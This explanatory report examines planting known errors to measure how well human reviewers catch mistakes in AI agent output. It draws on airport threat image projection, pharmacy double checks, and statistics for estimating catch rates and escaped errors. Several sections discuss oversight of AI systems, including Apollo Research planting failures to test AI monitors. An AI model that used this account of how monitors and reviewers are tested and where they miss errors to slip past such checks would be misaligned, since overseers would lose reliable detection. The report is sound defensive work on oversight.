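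Among the 119 students in the analysis, those who got detailed information responded faster than those who got no feedback. The happy and angry faces made no reliable difference, and none of the feedback changed how many targets students caught or how many false alarms they raised. Diaz and Hancock conclude that feedback works mainly through information. But the students who saw the faces did not report being more motivated than the others, so we can learn little from the experiment about the effect of greater motivation. The task may also have been too easy, since students caught more targets as the session went on.

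Planted errors could also affect how much a reviewer trusts the agent, which none of these experiments tested. A reviewer who finds a wrong refund and believes the agent made it has a reason to check the next draft more carefully. If a message then reveals that somebody planted the error, that reason disappears. Feedback that keeps errors seeming common might therefore also restore the reviewer's trust in the agent.

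## Threat image projection at airports

Threat image projection (TIP) software, which plants targets among the real items that airport screeners check, appeared in the 1990s, and most airports worldwide now use it, according to *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025). TIP clearly lets supervisors measure how many projected threats each screener finds, but it is much harder to show that it makes screeners better at finding real bombs.

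### One image from library to record

To make the image of a projected gun, technicians X-ray a real gun from several angles and store the scans in a library. In Britain, the defence company QinetiQ manages the set of items that appear in these images. When another company builds a library from these items, QinetiQ checks the images for the government, as it explains in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

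A supervisor then chooses the settings. On Rapiscan machines, these include how often images appear, the time limits for decisions, and the mix of threat types.

When a passenger's bag goes through the scanner, the software occasionally lays an image of a gun from the library over the image of the bag. The screener sees a single picture, with no sign that it is a test. A screener who spots a threat presses a key and learns at once whether it was projected.

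The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) specifies when a message must appear:

| | Threat was projected | No threat was projected |
|---|---|---|
| Screener reports a threat | Message, shown with the image | Message |
| Screener clears the bag | Message, shown with the image | No message |

The system must also tell the screener if it tried to project an image and visibly failed. Each message stays on the screen until the screener dismisses it.

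TIP alerts screeners to every projected threat they miss, but not to the real threats they miss. A screener who clears a bag and gets no message knows only that the software had not projected a threat into it, and the bag could still contain a real bomb.

Screeners log in with a personal identifier, and the system keeps their results for at least 12 months. It records hits, misses and response times, so supervisors can assess individual screeners. It also records how often screeners report a threat in a bag without a projected image. Real threats are so rare that this "non-TIP alarm rate" is nearly the same as the false-alarm rate.

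Some systems instead show a ready-made picture of a whole bag with a threat inside. Airports mostly use this method for checked baggage, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre that also sells software for analysing TIP data. It also works for cabin baggage if the screener sits in another room, because a screener beside the conveyor belt could see that the bag in the picture wasn't there.

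### What the rules require and what they hide

TIP is a legal requirement under national and international security rules, according to Wang, Megherbi and Breckon (2020), in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP) Within 3D X-ray*. Britain regulates the use of TIP on cabin baggage, and QinetiQ sends the authorities a monthly analysis of the results. The US Transportation Security Administration described daily use of TIP on carry-on bags in *Threat Image Projection*, a web page archived in 2009.

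Under the European Commission's 2015 regulation, screeners who operate X-ray equipment must normally do at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. One option is to use a training library of at least 1,000 images of 250 different threat articles. TIP can replace these hours only if its library has at least 6,000 images of 1,500 articles and the screener spends at least a third of their working time on the equipment.

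Wang and colleagues give a smaller minimum of 1,000 images and 250 objects for TIP libraries, with at least 100 images replaced each year. They cite a 2017 circular for Britain's overseas territories, not the EU regulation. Libraries need new images because new kinds of threat appear and screeners become familiar with the old images, according to an earlier EU rule, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008).

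How often images appear is not public. Under the 2008 regulation, there should be a minimum and a maximum percentage of bags with projected threats, but the published text gives neither number, and its annex is secret. The Commission's reason is that people could use the performance requirements for security equipment to get around the controls.

Another rule sets a rough upper limit on how many ready-made pictures a screener can be shown. The system must reasonably ensure that a screener does not see the same picture twice within 12 months. If a screener works 220 days a year, a library of 1,000 pictures can supply at most four or five a day, and a library of 6,000 about 27. If the screener also checks 600 bags a day (a made-up figure), those limits equal about 0.8 and 4.5 planted threats per 100 real bags. The laboratory experiments that improved detection planted 20 or more per 100. The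 limit doesn't apply when the software lays stored threats over images of passengers' own bags, because the same gun then appears in a different picture each time.

Most results are secret too. In *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance* (2008), Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues analysed 16,329 projected images that about 700 screeners at a large European airport saw in the first half of 2007. Their graphs show that hit rates fell when a threat was at an unusual angle or hidden behind other objects, but they omit the hit rates themselves for confidentiality.

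Riz à Porta and colleagues are more open, reporting that screeners at the large European airport they studied missed 11.7% of projected threats. Keeping such figures from attackers is sensible, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to compare airports or check whether TIP has made any of them safer.

Rules for running the system also matter. The US government audit *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not given enough guidance on TIP settings or established controls over the use of restricted passwords. The EU regulation requires each system to have an administrator and to restrict access to its controls.

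### Does TIP help screeners find real threats?

Wang and colleagues call TIP "highly effective" at improving screeners' vigilance and performance. They cite a 2009 conference paper by Cutler and Paddock, among other work, but don't quantify the improvement. They also write that research suggests screeners are more attentive when they know TIP is running, but their source is the circular for the overseas territories.

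Testing these claims is hard because an airport can measure a TIP hit rate only while TIP is running, so it has no hit rate from a period without TIP for comparison. A rising hit rate could also come from screeners' familiarity with the library or from other training. In a separate test of 200 screeners at five European sites, Schwaninger and colleagues found that those with more hours of computer-based training had higher sensitivity (a correlation of 0.63).

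A fair test needs threats that don't come from the TIP system. For example, undercover staff could carry dummy bombs through some checkpoints with TIP and some without it. A cheaper option is to test screeners on a separate set of images before and after they use TIP.

The FAA chose separate images. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes how the FAA planned to evaluate TIP for checked baggage at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila airports. The CTX 5000 is a scanner that flags possible explosives, and a person then decides whether each alarm is real.

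They expected screeners to get worse without TIP. Screeners who never see a bomb lose vigilance, grow reluctant to report bags that nearly always turn out to be harmless, and forget the steps for examining a suspicious image. Projected bombs would give them practice as well as more frequent targets.

Under the plan, newly trained screeners would take a test on stored images, work for eight hours without TIP and then for two weeks with it, and take a second test. For the next two months, they would see projected images less often. The minimum standard for success was a second score roughly equal to the first.

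This is a weak test of whether TIP improves detection. Every screener would use TIP, so there would be no comparison group. People new to a complicated scanner might improve after two weeks of practice anyway, so unchanged scores could even mean that TIP had held them back. The planners expected only a small number of screeners and would accept up to a 35% chance of missing a real difference. The plan contains no results, so it is evidence only of what the FAA hoped TIP would do.

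Four years later, the FAA planned a study of whether projected threats are as realistic as physical ones. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed comparing screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on real threat items, projected threats and ready-made pictures. Similar scores on all three would support using TIP scores as a measure of how well people find real weapons, but wouldn't show that using TIP improves those scores.

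Wang and colleagues report a less encouraging result from video surveillance. Donald (2015) tested inserted images with people watching security cameras and found that the images did not improve detection of significant events. Wang and colleagues caution that inserting objects into video is quite different from inserting them into X-rays. The result is also consistent with the probe experiments, in which planted targets helped people find only similar targets, since an object pasted into a scene may have little in common with a theft or a fight.

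TIP at airports should do better on this point, because a projected gun closely resembles a real one and a large library covers many kinds of threat. The laboratory evidence therefore makes some benefit plausible. But that evidence comes mostly from experiments with far more planted targets than an airport may use, and none of the airport studies described here measured how TIP affects the detection of real threats or undercover test items.

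### When the image looks wrong

A projected threat is a fair test only if it looks real. Screeners have told researchers that they sometimes spot one because it looks artificial. That could inflate their scores and teach them to look for signs of editing instead of bombs.

For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger first interviewed screeners about how they can tell that a threat is projected. The two main problems were placement, where the threat seems to pass through another object, such as the solid heel of a shoe, and alignment, where it lies at an odd angle, such as a bomb tilted at 45 degrees when everything around it lies flat. Screeners also mentioned wrong colours and sizes, and pale halos around the threat.

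Other screeners then rated 600 projected images from a European airport. At least 12 people rated each image, and the researchers counted a problem as present if the average rating was at least 5 out of 7.

| Problem | All images | Threat in a bag | Threat among loose items in a tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad placement | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Bad alignment | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| Any visual artifact | 24% | 7% | 45% |
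| Unrealistic scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Artifact or unrealistic scenario | 34% | 8% | 65% |

An image can be technically flawless and still show an unlikely scene. The software could place a threat somewhere plausible in most bags, but often not in trays, since presumably few attackers would put a bomb in an open tray beside their keys and belt.

#### How much artifacts help

In their 2025 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues measured whether these flaws made threats easier to find. They showed the images to 83 professional screeners who had not taken part in the earlier study. Each screener judged 600 images, 150 of which contained a projected threat.

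The researchers then used a path model, a set of linked regressions based on assumptions about what causes what. In this model, the angle of the threat and the contents of the bag affect how much other objects cover the threat and whether it looks artificial. All of these can affect how many screeners miss it. Artifacts are more common in simple images, where threats are easier to see anyway, so the model separates the effect of an artifact from the effect of a simple image.

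Bad alignment made threats easier to find, but bad placement had no reliable effect. The researchers suggest that an object at an odd angle attracts a screener's attention before they know what it is. But a screener can notice that a bomb passes through a shoe only after distinguishing the bomb from the shoe.

Bad alignment helped screeners only slightly. On average, badly aligned images scored 2.17 points higher on the seven-point alignment scale than other images, and each point lowered the miss rate by about three percentage points, so screeners were about 6.5 percentage points less likely to miss the threats in them. Since only about one image in six was badly aligned, removing the problem would raise the airport's overall miss rate by about 1.1 percentage points, from 11.7% to 12.8%. The angle of the threat and how much other objects covered it had a combined effect about five times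 as large as that of alignment.

Simple bags inflated the scores much more than artifacts did. When the researchers left out low-complexity images, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so an airport's 88% hit rate on projected threats likely overstates how often its screeners would find a real bomb.

The researchers conclude that screeners mainly look for threats, not artifacts. Their best argument is that screeners at the airport found 88% of projected threats, although only about one in six was badly aligned. However, the model relies on correlations, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on its assumptions about causes. The test also included only projected threats, so the study can't show whether a habit of looking for artifacts makes people miss real bombs.

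#### Making better fakes

The simplest remedy is to project threats into more complex images. Only 6% of images of at least medium complexity had artifacts, compared with 24% of all images. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting fewer threats into simple images, but not stopping altogether. If threats never appeared in trays, screeners might learn that trays are safe. Some kinds of bags may already contain fewer projected threats by accident. Schwaninger and colleagues suspected that projections failed more often with certain bags, such as small ones.

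Ready-made pictures allow more control, because staff can inspect each one before it enters the library. Cormier and Fobes also planned to insert some harmless images that had set off the scanner's alarm, along with the images of bombs. If screeners reported these harmless images more often than ordinary false alarms, they were probably recognising that an image had been inserted instead of judging what was in it.

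Newer scanners make realistic projection harder because they produce three-dimensional images that a screener can rotate. In a flat X-ray, software can lay one image over another. In three dimensions, a gun that overlaps a laptop or floats in mid-air looks wrong. Wang and colleagues' method first separates the threat from its background and maps the empty spaces in the bag. It then searches for a position and angle that avoid solid objects, favoring places low in the bag so that the threat doesn't seem to float. If there isn't enough empty space, it puts the threat among low-density items such as clothes. Finally, it adds the streaks that metal causes in these scans.

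In the published version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report that people judged 90.25% of the resulting images to be good, 7% to have minor flaws and 2.75% to be bad. An earlier version defined a minor flaw as one that took more than two minutes of careful inspection to find, which is far longer than a screener normally spends on a bag. People were judging how the images looked, and the researchers did not test whether working screeners could tell the images from real threats.

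### Long sessions at the screen

EU rules normally limit continuous screening of cabin baggage to 20 minutes, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. The limit is meant to counter the vigilance decrement, which TIP might also reduce by giving screeners more to find.

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used TIP data from airport checkpoints to study how detection changed over a shift. According to CASRA's summary, when the workload was high, performance began to fall after ten minutes. The hit rate dropped by 2% at first and then fell faster as the shift went on.

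The decline occurred while TIP was running, so TIP did not prevent it at that workload and those settings. TIP may still have made the decline smaller, as artificial signals did for sonar operators, but there was no comparison group to test this. TIP did make it possible to measure the decline, because real threats are too rare to give a hit rate for each part of a shift.

In the same newsletter, Buser and Sterchi describe a study with Oslo Airport that found no decline. Screeners looked at simulated cabin baggage for 60 minutes, one group without a break and the other in three 20-minute periods with ten-minute breaks between them. They had 12 seconds to judge each image. If they thought it contained a threat, they had to mark the threat's position and say whether it was a gun, a knife or a bomb.

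The hit rate stayed steady for the whole hour in both groups. False alarms fell slightly during the first 20 minutes and then levelled off. Breaks made no difference to detection, but people who worked without them reported more stress (1.7 versus 1.4 on a five-point scale).

Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. The Oslo screeners knew they were being tested, which may have kept them attentive for longer, and the task simulated screening from a quiet office rather than a busy checkpoint. They also did it only once, whereas working screeners would repeat such sessions several times a day for months. Tests like this usually contain many more threats than real baggage, which could also help people stay alert.

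*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) covers breaks and target prevalence in a 60-minute screening task and probably reports the same research. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite it as evidence that screeners are less likely to detect threats when threats are rare. If both findings are right, people can perform steadily for an hour and still miss many of the rare threats.

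Buser and Sterchi advise airports that want longer sessions to test them carefully first and to monitor screeners' stress as well as their detection rates. People varied widely in how stressful they found the hour, especially in the group without breaks, so a session length that suits the average screener may be too long for some.

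## Planting errors in an agent queue and scoring the reviewers

An organisation can copy the airport procedure by planting altered text in a queue of agent drafts, instead of images of guns in X-rays. Missing a planted error could do more harm here than at an airport, where the bag with the projected gun is harmless, because a reviewer who approves a planted refund could send real money to a customer.

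### One seed from start to finish

Suppose the online shop wants to plant errors in its queue of refund drafts. A small team that does not include the reviewers starts by listing mistakes the agent has made. It can find them in rejected drafts, refunds the shop later reversed and customer complaints. Complaints are especially useful because a list based only on rejected drafts would leave out the errors reviewers missed.

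Say the list shows that the agent sometimes refunds the price of the wrong item. The team looks for a closed case in which the agent could have made this mistake but didn't. One customer bought a coat for $84 and a scarf for $36, sent back the scarf and got $36. The team copies the case and changes the amount:

| | Correct draft | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| Refund command | Pay $36 | Pay $84 |
| Message to the customer | $36 for the scarf | $84 for the scarf |
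| Agent's note to the reviewer | Scarf returned, refund $36 | Scarf returned, refund $84 |
| Order record | Coat $84, scarf $36 | Unchanged |
| Warehouse record | Scarf received | Unchanged |

A reviewer can catch this error by comparing the draft with the order record. The wrong amount has to appear in all three parts of the draft. If only the refund command changed, the reviewer could notice the mismatch within the draft without opening the order, and the planted error would be much easier to catch than the real one.

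The copied case also needs a new name and order number, and its own copies of the order and warehouse records. Otherwise, a reviewer who opened the real order would see that the shop had paid the refund weeks ago.

Someone who did not write the seed then checks it without time pressure. They confirm that the refund breaks the shop's rules and that a reviewer could tell this from the available records. They also look for anything that could reveal that the error was planted, such as a date that doesn't fit.

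Software then inserts the seed at a random point in the queue. To average ten seeds among 200 real drafts, it can give each of the 210 places a 1-in-21 chance of holding a seed. The number of seeds then varies from day to day, usually between 4 and 16. If there were always ten, a reviewer who found them all early would know that the rest of the day's drafts contained no more seeds.

The most important safeguard is to block a seeded refund whatever the reviewer decides. The payment system should enforce the block, not the review screen, because reviewers can often edit a draft as well as approve or reject it. The block also has to cover the message to the customer. The team needs to keep seeds out of the shop's accounts and any data used to train the agent. Before the first seed goes live, the team should approve a few itself and confirm that no money moves.

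As soon as the reviewer decides, a message identifies the item as a seed and points out the error. The software logs the error type, the reviewer, the decision, the time spent and the queue length.

A seed should count as caught only if the reviewer identifies the right problem. Someone who rejects the scarf refund because the reply sounds rude has not noticed the wrong amount. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, apply a similar rule to AI systems that review scientific papers. A comment counts as a detection only if it quotes the altered passage and explains the error planted there.

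The team could instead alter a live draft, which avoids copying records but makes a real customer wait. The reviewer would then have to check the original draft as well. Similarly, airport screeners who find a projected threat have to examine the bag again without it, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

### Making seeds resemble real errors

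Planted errors have to resemble real ones, partly because planted targets seem to improve detection only of similar targets. Resemblance matters just as much for measurement, since the catch rate depends on how hard the planted errors are to spot. The same reviewers could look excellent if the planted errors were $3,600 refunds for a $36 scarf, and terrible if they were $36.50 refunds.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers to test AI reviewers, and graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. For almost every reviewer, the average detection rate rose with severity. Reporting a separate catch rate for each grade prevents many easy planted errors from hiding poor performance on hard ones. But the grades are comparable only within one type of error, and Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their mix of errors may not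 match the mix that occurs naturally.

They also gave the reviewers clean copies of the papers to measure false alarms. A team could also reword some correct drafts without introducing errors. If reviewers rejected 10% of these but only 2% of unedited correct drafts, they would probably be reacting to signs of editing.

The most realistic errors to plant are ones the agent has already made, since nobody has to imagine what it might do. But a good agent may have made few. An improved agent may also no longer make the same mistakes, so the team should review its list of error types whenever the agent changes.

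### Checking seeds that a machine has written

A reviewer who gets ten planted errors a day would need about 2,200 in a working year. Few teams could write that many by hand, so they will probably ask an AI model to write them.

Nguyen and colleagues describe one such system, in which software first finds passages in a paper where an error could go, such as equations or claims about results. A model then rewrites some of them and explains why each new version is wrong. Simple checks remove edits that break the formatting, and a second model removes edits that look like typos or aren't errors at all.

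Even after this filtering, some of the errors were doubtful. When Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 by hand, they judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. That is 82.5% valid, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 91%. Many of the doubtful ones involved changed numbers, so planting errors in refund amounts may be unreliable. For example, if the shop lets its agent add up to $5 as a goodwill gesture, changing a refund from $36 to $40 does not create an error.

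Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, got a similar result with a stricter process. They made small changes to descriptions of machine-learning experiments so that each contained a flaw in its method. The typical change affected 2% of the text. Automatic checks confirmed that a reader could find the flaw without consulting the original paper and that no odd wording gave it away. People who examined a sample estimated that 86% of the items were valid (95% interval 81% to 91%).

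Refund rules are more definite than scientific method, so a shop might do better than this. But invalid seeds distort scores. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of real errors and rightly approves everything else. If only 82.5% of the seeds are real errors, this reviewer's score falls to 66%. The reviewer would also be told they had missed errors that weren't there, which could teach them to reject good drafts.

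A model that writes the planted errors may also produce the kinds that models detect easily. Nguyen and colleagues raise this concern about their own test, because the AI reviewers might share the error-writing model's biases and so score too well. Human reviewers' scores could be biased in either direction. Still, an agent's real errors are ones it failed to detect in its own work, so planted errors that seem obvious to a similar model may not resemble them well.

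Automatic filters can also make seeds too hard. Ebadian and colleagues removed items that several models had already solved, to make their test challenging. A shop should do this only if a similar AI checker screens real drafts before people see them. Reviewers then see only the real errors the checker missed, so the seeds should be errors it missed too.

### Who plants errors already

Some other fields plant errors routinely, but for AI agents there seem to be only proposals and experiments, with no published results from a live queue.

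Besides airports, clinical laboratories are the clearest precedent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that US laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. In data labelling, the DiagnosUs contests score people on images with known answers.

Pharmacy researchers have planted errors to test how well people check prescriptions. Pharmacy Times' *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (2003) reports that people found 93% to 97% of artificial errors in simulated orders and medication carts when they checked another person's work independently. A check misses about 5% of errors on average, according to the article.

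Later results were worse. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Two thirds of pharmacists miss at least one of five dispensing errors* (2014) describes a test in which 103 community pharmacists had 25 minutes to check 50 medicines against prescriptions. They did not know that five of the items contained deliberate errors. Of the 103, 36 found all five errors and 49 missed one. The other 18 must have missed at least two each, so the group missed at least 85 of 515 errors, or 17%. Some pharmacists had to memorise numbers or deal with an interruption while checking, which may partly explain the difference. Both sets of results come from simulations, where a missed error could not reach a patient.

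AI regulators have gone less far. A draft assessment by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's *Human review*, a guidance page on AI decisions, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" to make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful. It lists these under "Options to consider", separately from the steps that meet the regulator's expectations. The exercises involve giving reviewers deliberately misleading information, but the single sentence on how they work is hard to follow and doesn't give enough detail to design one.

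Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal for AI agents in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department. They recommend planting known bad outputs, or replays of near misses, among the actions that people approve. For replays, reviewers would first establish the right answer with plenty of time, then face similar cases under a normal workload. If they caught 90% of errors with plenty of time but only 75% under the normal workload, the workload would be a likely cause of the difference.

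Reid and colleagues would monitor the catch rate, how long requests wait in the queue and how long reviewers spend on each one. If reviewers could not sustain the workload, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI in software security, recommends tracking reviewers' catch rate on planted faults over time as a sign of vigilance. It also proposes separately testing how many faults reviewers can find without the machine's help. Comparing the two results could show whether a reviewer lacks the skill to find an error or has the skill but isn't using it.

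*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that governments set standards for AI companies to report the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and people. Apollo has already planted failures to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. But Apollo says nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people behind those monitors. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

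The overall share that Apollo proposes would show little about the human reviewers unless the companies also scored them separately. Anthropic's reviewers see so few of the flagged transcripts that a flagged seed would have a 1-in-2,000 chance of reaching one of them if the choice were random. Automatic filters come first, so the choice isn't random, but most seeds would still test only the automated steps. To score the reviewers, a company would have to plant seeds among the transcripts they read.

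### Why few reported errors can be good or bad news

Without seeds, a manager sees only how many errors reviewers report. If somebody confirms each report, the expected number of confirmed errors is

drafts reviewed × error rate × catch rate.

A low number can therefore come from a low error rate or a low catch rate. In each row below, reviewers find nine errors in 5,000 drafts:

| Drafts with an error | Errors present | Catch rate | Errors found | Errors that escape |
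|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 12 | 75% | 9 | 3 |
| 0.6% | 30 | 30% | 9 | 21 |
| 1.8% | 90 | 10% | 9 | 81 |

The manager's weekly figures would look the same in all three cases. A fall in reported errors is just as ambiguous, because reviewers may become less attentive as the agent improves. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, who runs information security at the technology company Infineo, describes reviewers who are so used to approving AI output, perhaps 99% of which is fine, that they also approve the one item they should question.

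Reviewers may not notice their own lapses. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 people accepted plausible AI output without evaluating it thoroughly and realised this only afterwards.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with its measured error rate, on the grounds that someone who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes is not really reviewing. This works only over many items. If 0.2% of drafts contain errors, even a perfect reviewer has a 14% chance of finding nothing wrong in 1,000 drafts, and a 5% chance in about 1,500. The comparison also requires an estimate of the error rate that doesn't come from reviewers' own reports.

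Planted errors let a team estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch. If reviewers catch most of the planted errors but report few real ones, the agent is probably good, at least on the kinds of error the team has planted. If they miss most of the planted errors, they may be missing real ones too, so the low number of reports is little evidence that the agent is good.

### Estimating how many errors escaped

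Suppose the shop's reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeds, or 75%. For a catch rate p measured on s seeds, a standard 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

[p + 1.92/s ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/s + 0.96/s²)] / (1 + 3.84/s).

If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 63% to 84%. The interval narrows slowly as more errors are planted. If they caught 180 of 240, it would still run from 69% to 80%.

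Now suppose the same reviewers found nine real errors over the same period. If they caught 75% of the real errors too, about 9/0.75 = 12 were present and three escaped. The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed this method in the 1970s for estimating how many bugs remain in a program. With k of s seeds caught and r real errors found, the estimates are

errors present = r × s/k

errors escaped = r × (s − k)/k.

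The estimate of three is rough. Allowing for chance in both counts, the number of escaped errors could plausibly be anything from zero to about nine. Planting more errors would narrow this range only a little, because even if the shop knew the catch rate was exactly 75%, the range would still run from zero to about eight. Most of the uncertainty comes from having found only nine real errors. If reviewers find none, the formula gives zero escaped errors even when their catch rate is very low.

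#### When seeds and real errors differ

Mills's method assumes that seeds are as easy to find as real errors. The table shows what happens to the shop's estimate of three escaped errors when this or a related assumption fails. The figures in the last column are expected values for made-up cases.

| What is wrong | Example | Errors that really escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds are easier than real errors | Reviewers catch only 50% of real errors | 9 |
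| Seeds appear only when reviewers are fresh | They catch 60% of real errors over the whole day | 6 |
| The agent makes a kind of error that nobody seeded | Reviewers overlook all five errors of that kind | 8 |
| Seeds are harder than real errors | Reviewers catch 90% of real errors | 1 |
| Some seeds are not errors | Reviewers rightly approve ten such seeds, so they caught 45 of 50 | 1 |
| Some reports are false alarms | Three of the nine reported drafts were correct | 2 |

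The first three problems are more dangerous because they make review look better than it is. They are also hard to notice, since the reviewers' results don't reveal a kind of error that everyone overlooks. By contrast, someone who checks each report will find the false alarms, and an audit can remove invalid seeds.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* distinguishes a checker's miss rate on independently planted flaws from its miss rate on the builder's own flaws. The two may differ, and only the second determines how many errors escape. If reviewers miss 25% of planted errors but 50% of the agent's own errors, the result on planted errors is half the miss rate that matters. Measuring the miss rate on the agent's own errors requires another way to find them, such as a careful second check of approved drafts.

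At the airport studied by Buser and colleagues, covert testers also tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items, a lower rate than for projected threats. Even a modest gap can lead to an underestimate of missed errors. If reviewers caught 90% of seeds but 79% of real errors, the seed rate would give an estimate of one missed error for every nine found, when the expected number is more than two.

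#### Different kinds of error

An average catch rate can hide large differences between types of error, even if every planted error is realistic. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the best AI reviewer caught 85% of errors in the design or analysis of experiments but only 47% of small changes to equations. People reviewing refunds could also catch some types of error much more often than others.

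Suppose half of the shop's 60 planted errors were wrong amounts and half involved the wrong order. Suppose also that reviewers caught 27 of the 30 wrong amounts (90%) and 18 of the 30 wrong orders (60%), for the same total of 45. If all nine real errors they found were wrong amounts, about ten were present and reviewers missed one. If all nine were wrong orders, about 15 were present and reviewers missed six.

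The shop should therefore estimate each kind of error separately and add the results, or plant the kinds in the same proportions as the agent makes them. Separate estimates need more seeds, because the 95% interval for 18 out of 30 is wide, from about 42% to 75%. Matching the agent's proportions is difficult because the shop knows them only from errors that somebody found, so it will probably plant too few of the kinds that people miss.

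### How many seeds it takes to judge one reviewer

Identifying which reviewers need help takes more seeds than judging a team, because luck has a large effect on one person's score. Suppose one reviewer catches 85% of errors in the long run and another catches 75%. If each sees ten seeds, the weaker reviewer will score at least as well as the stronger one about 39% of the time. With 60 seeds each, this still happens about 10% of the time.

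For assessing airport screeners, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend combining enough data for statistical analysis and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners have to find. They also advise accounting for each image's difficulty, since one screener may happen to get harder images than another.

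Buser and colleagues later measured how many images it takes. They analysed about 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The EU keeps its limits on projection secret, but Buser and colleagues say that 1% to 4% of bags usually have a projected threat. This airport aimed for 2.9%.

They judged the scores by their *reliability*, the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences in performance and not from chance. To estimate it, they repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and calculated how closely the halves agreed across screeners. Half the images give a less reliable score than all of them, so they used the Spearman–Brown formula to adjust for the number of images. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

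r₂ = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁].

Going from 0.7 to 0.9, for example, takes almost four times as many images. The formula matched the airport's data well. The table shows how many projected threats each screener had to see in a six-month period:

| Reliability | Suitable for | First period | Last period | Average of all eight periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 93 | 189 | 125 |
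| 0.8 | Decisions about a person, at minimum | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | Decisions about a person, ideally | 357 | 728 | 481 |

Screeners saw an average of 345 projected threats in six months, so the typical screener had enough for a reliability of 0.8 but not 0.9. In the last period, no screener saw the 728 needed for 0.9.

As more screeners approached a 100% hit rate, their scores differed less, so it took more images to tell them apart. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate nears 90%. They could not determine whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had just become familiar with the images.

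At ten seeds a day, a reviewer in the shop would see 125 in two and a half weeks and 481 in about ten weeks. At one a day, reaching those totals would take about six months and nearly two years, and both the agent and the reviewer might have changed by then. The airport's numbers are only a guide because they depend on how much people differ, and fewer seeds would be enough if the shop's reviewers varied more than the screeners did.

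Better seeds can also reduce the number needed. According to Buser and colleagues, Hofer and Schwaninger found that screeners' scores were reliable for checked baggage (reliability above 0.7) but not for cabin baggage (0.58 at most). High hit rates may have compressed the cabin screeners' scores. Another possible reason is that the checked-baggage system used ready-made pictures, so staff could remove any that were unrealistic, too easy or too hard.

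A reliable score is useful only if it reflects how well someone finds real threats. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between projected-threat scores and covert-test results in one dataset and none in another. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests. A screener whose hit rate on projected threats was one standard deviation above average had nearly 1.5 times the average screener's odds of finding the item in a covert test. Compared with an average screener's 79% chance, that would be a chance of about 85%.

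Scores on planted targets can help identify stronger and weaker reviewers, even though they overstate how many real errors either would catch. The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Because such consequences matter so much to the individual, a company would need a few hundred well-made planted errors per reviewer before imposing them. Sixty planted errors spread over six reviewers are enough to estimate the team's catch rate roughly, but ten each are too few to show who is responsible for the misses.

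## What planted errors cost and what else the hours could buy

Every planted error takes time that a reviewer could spend on a real draft. Someone also has to create the error, and it can do harm if it ends up in work that people use. Whether planting errors is worthwhile depends on how many a team needs and what else the team could do with the hours.

### The number of seeds

Suppose a reviewer checks N real drafts, a share r of which contain errors, and the team adds s seeds. The reviewer then meets rN + s errors in N + s items, so the seen prevalence is

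q = (rN + s)/(N + s).

Solving for s gives

s = N(q − r)/(1 − q).

For 1,000 real drafts, two of them faulty (r = 0.2%), the formula gives these results:

| Seen prevalence | Seeds needed | Seeds as a share of all items | Real errors as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 51 | 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 109 | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 996 | 50% | 0.2% |
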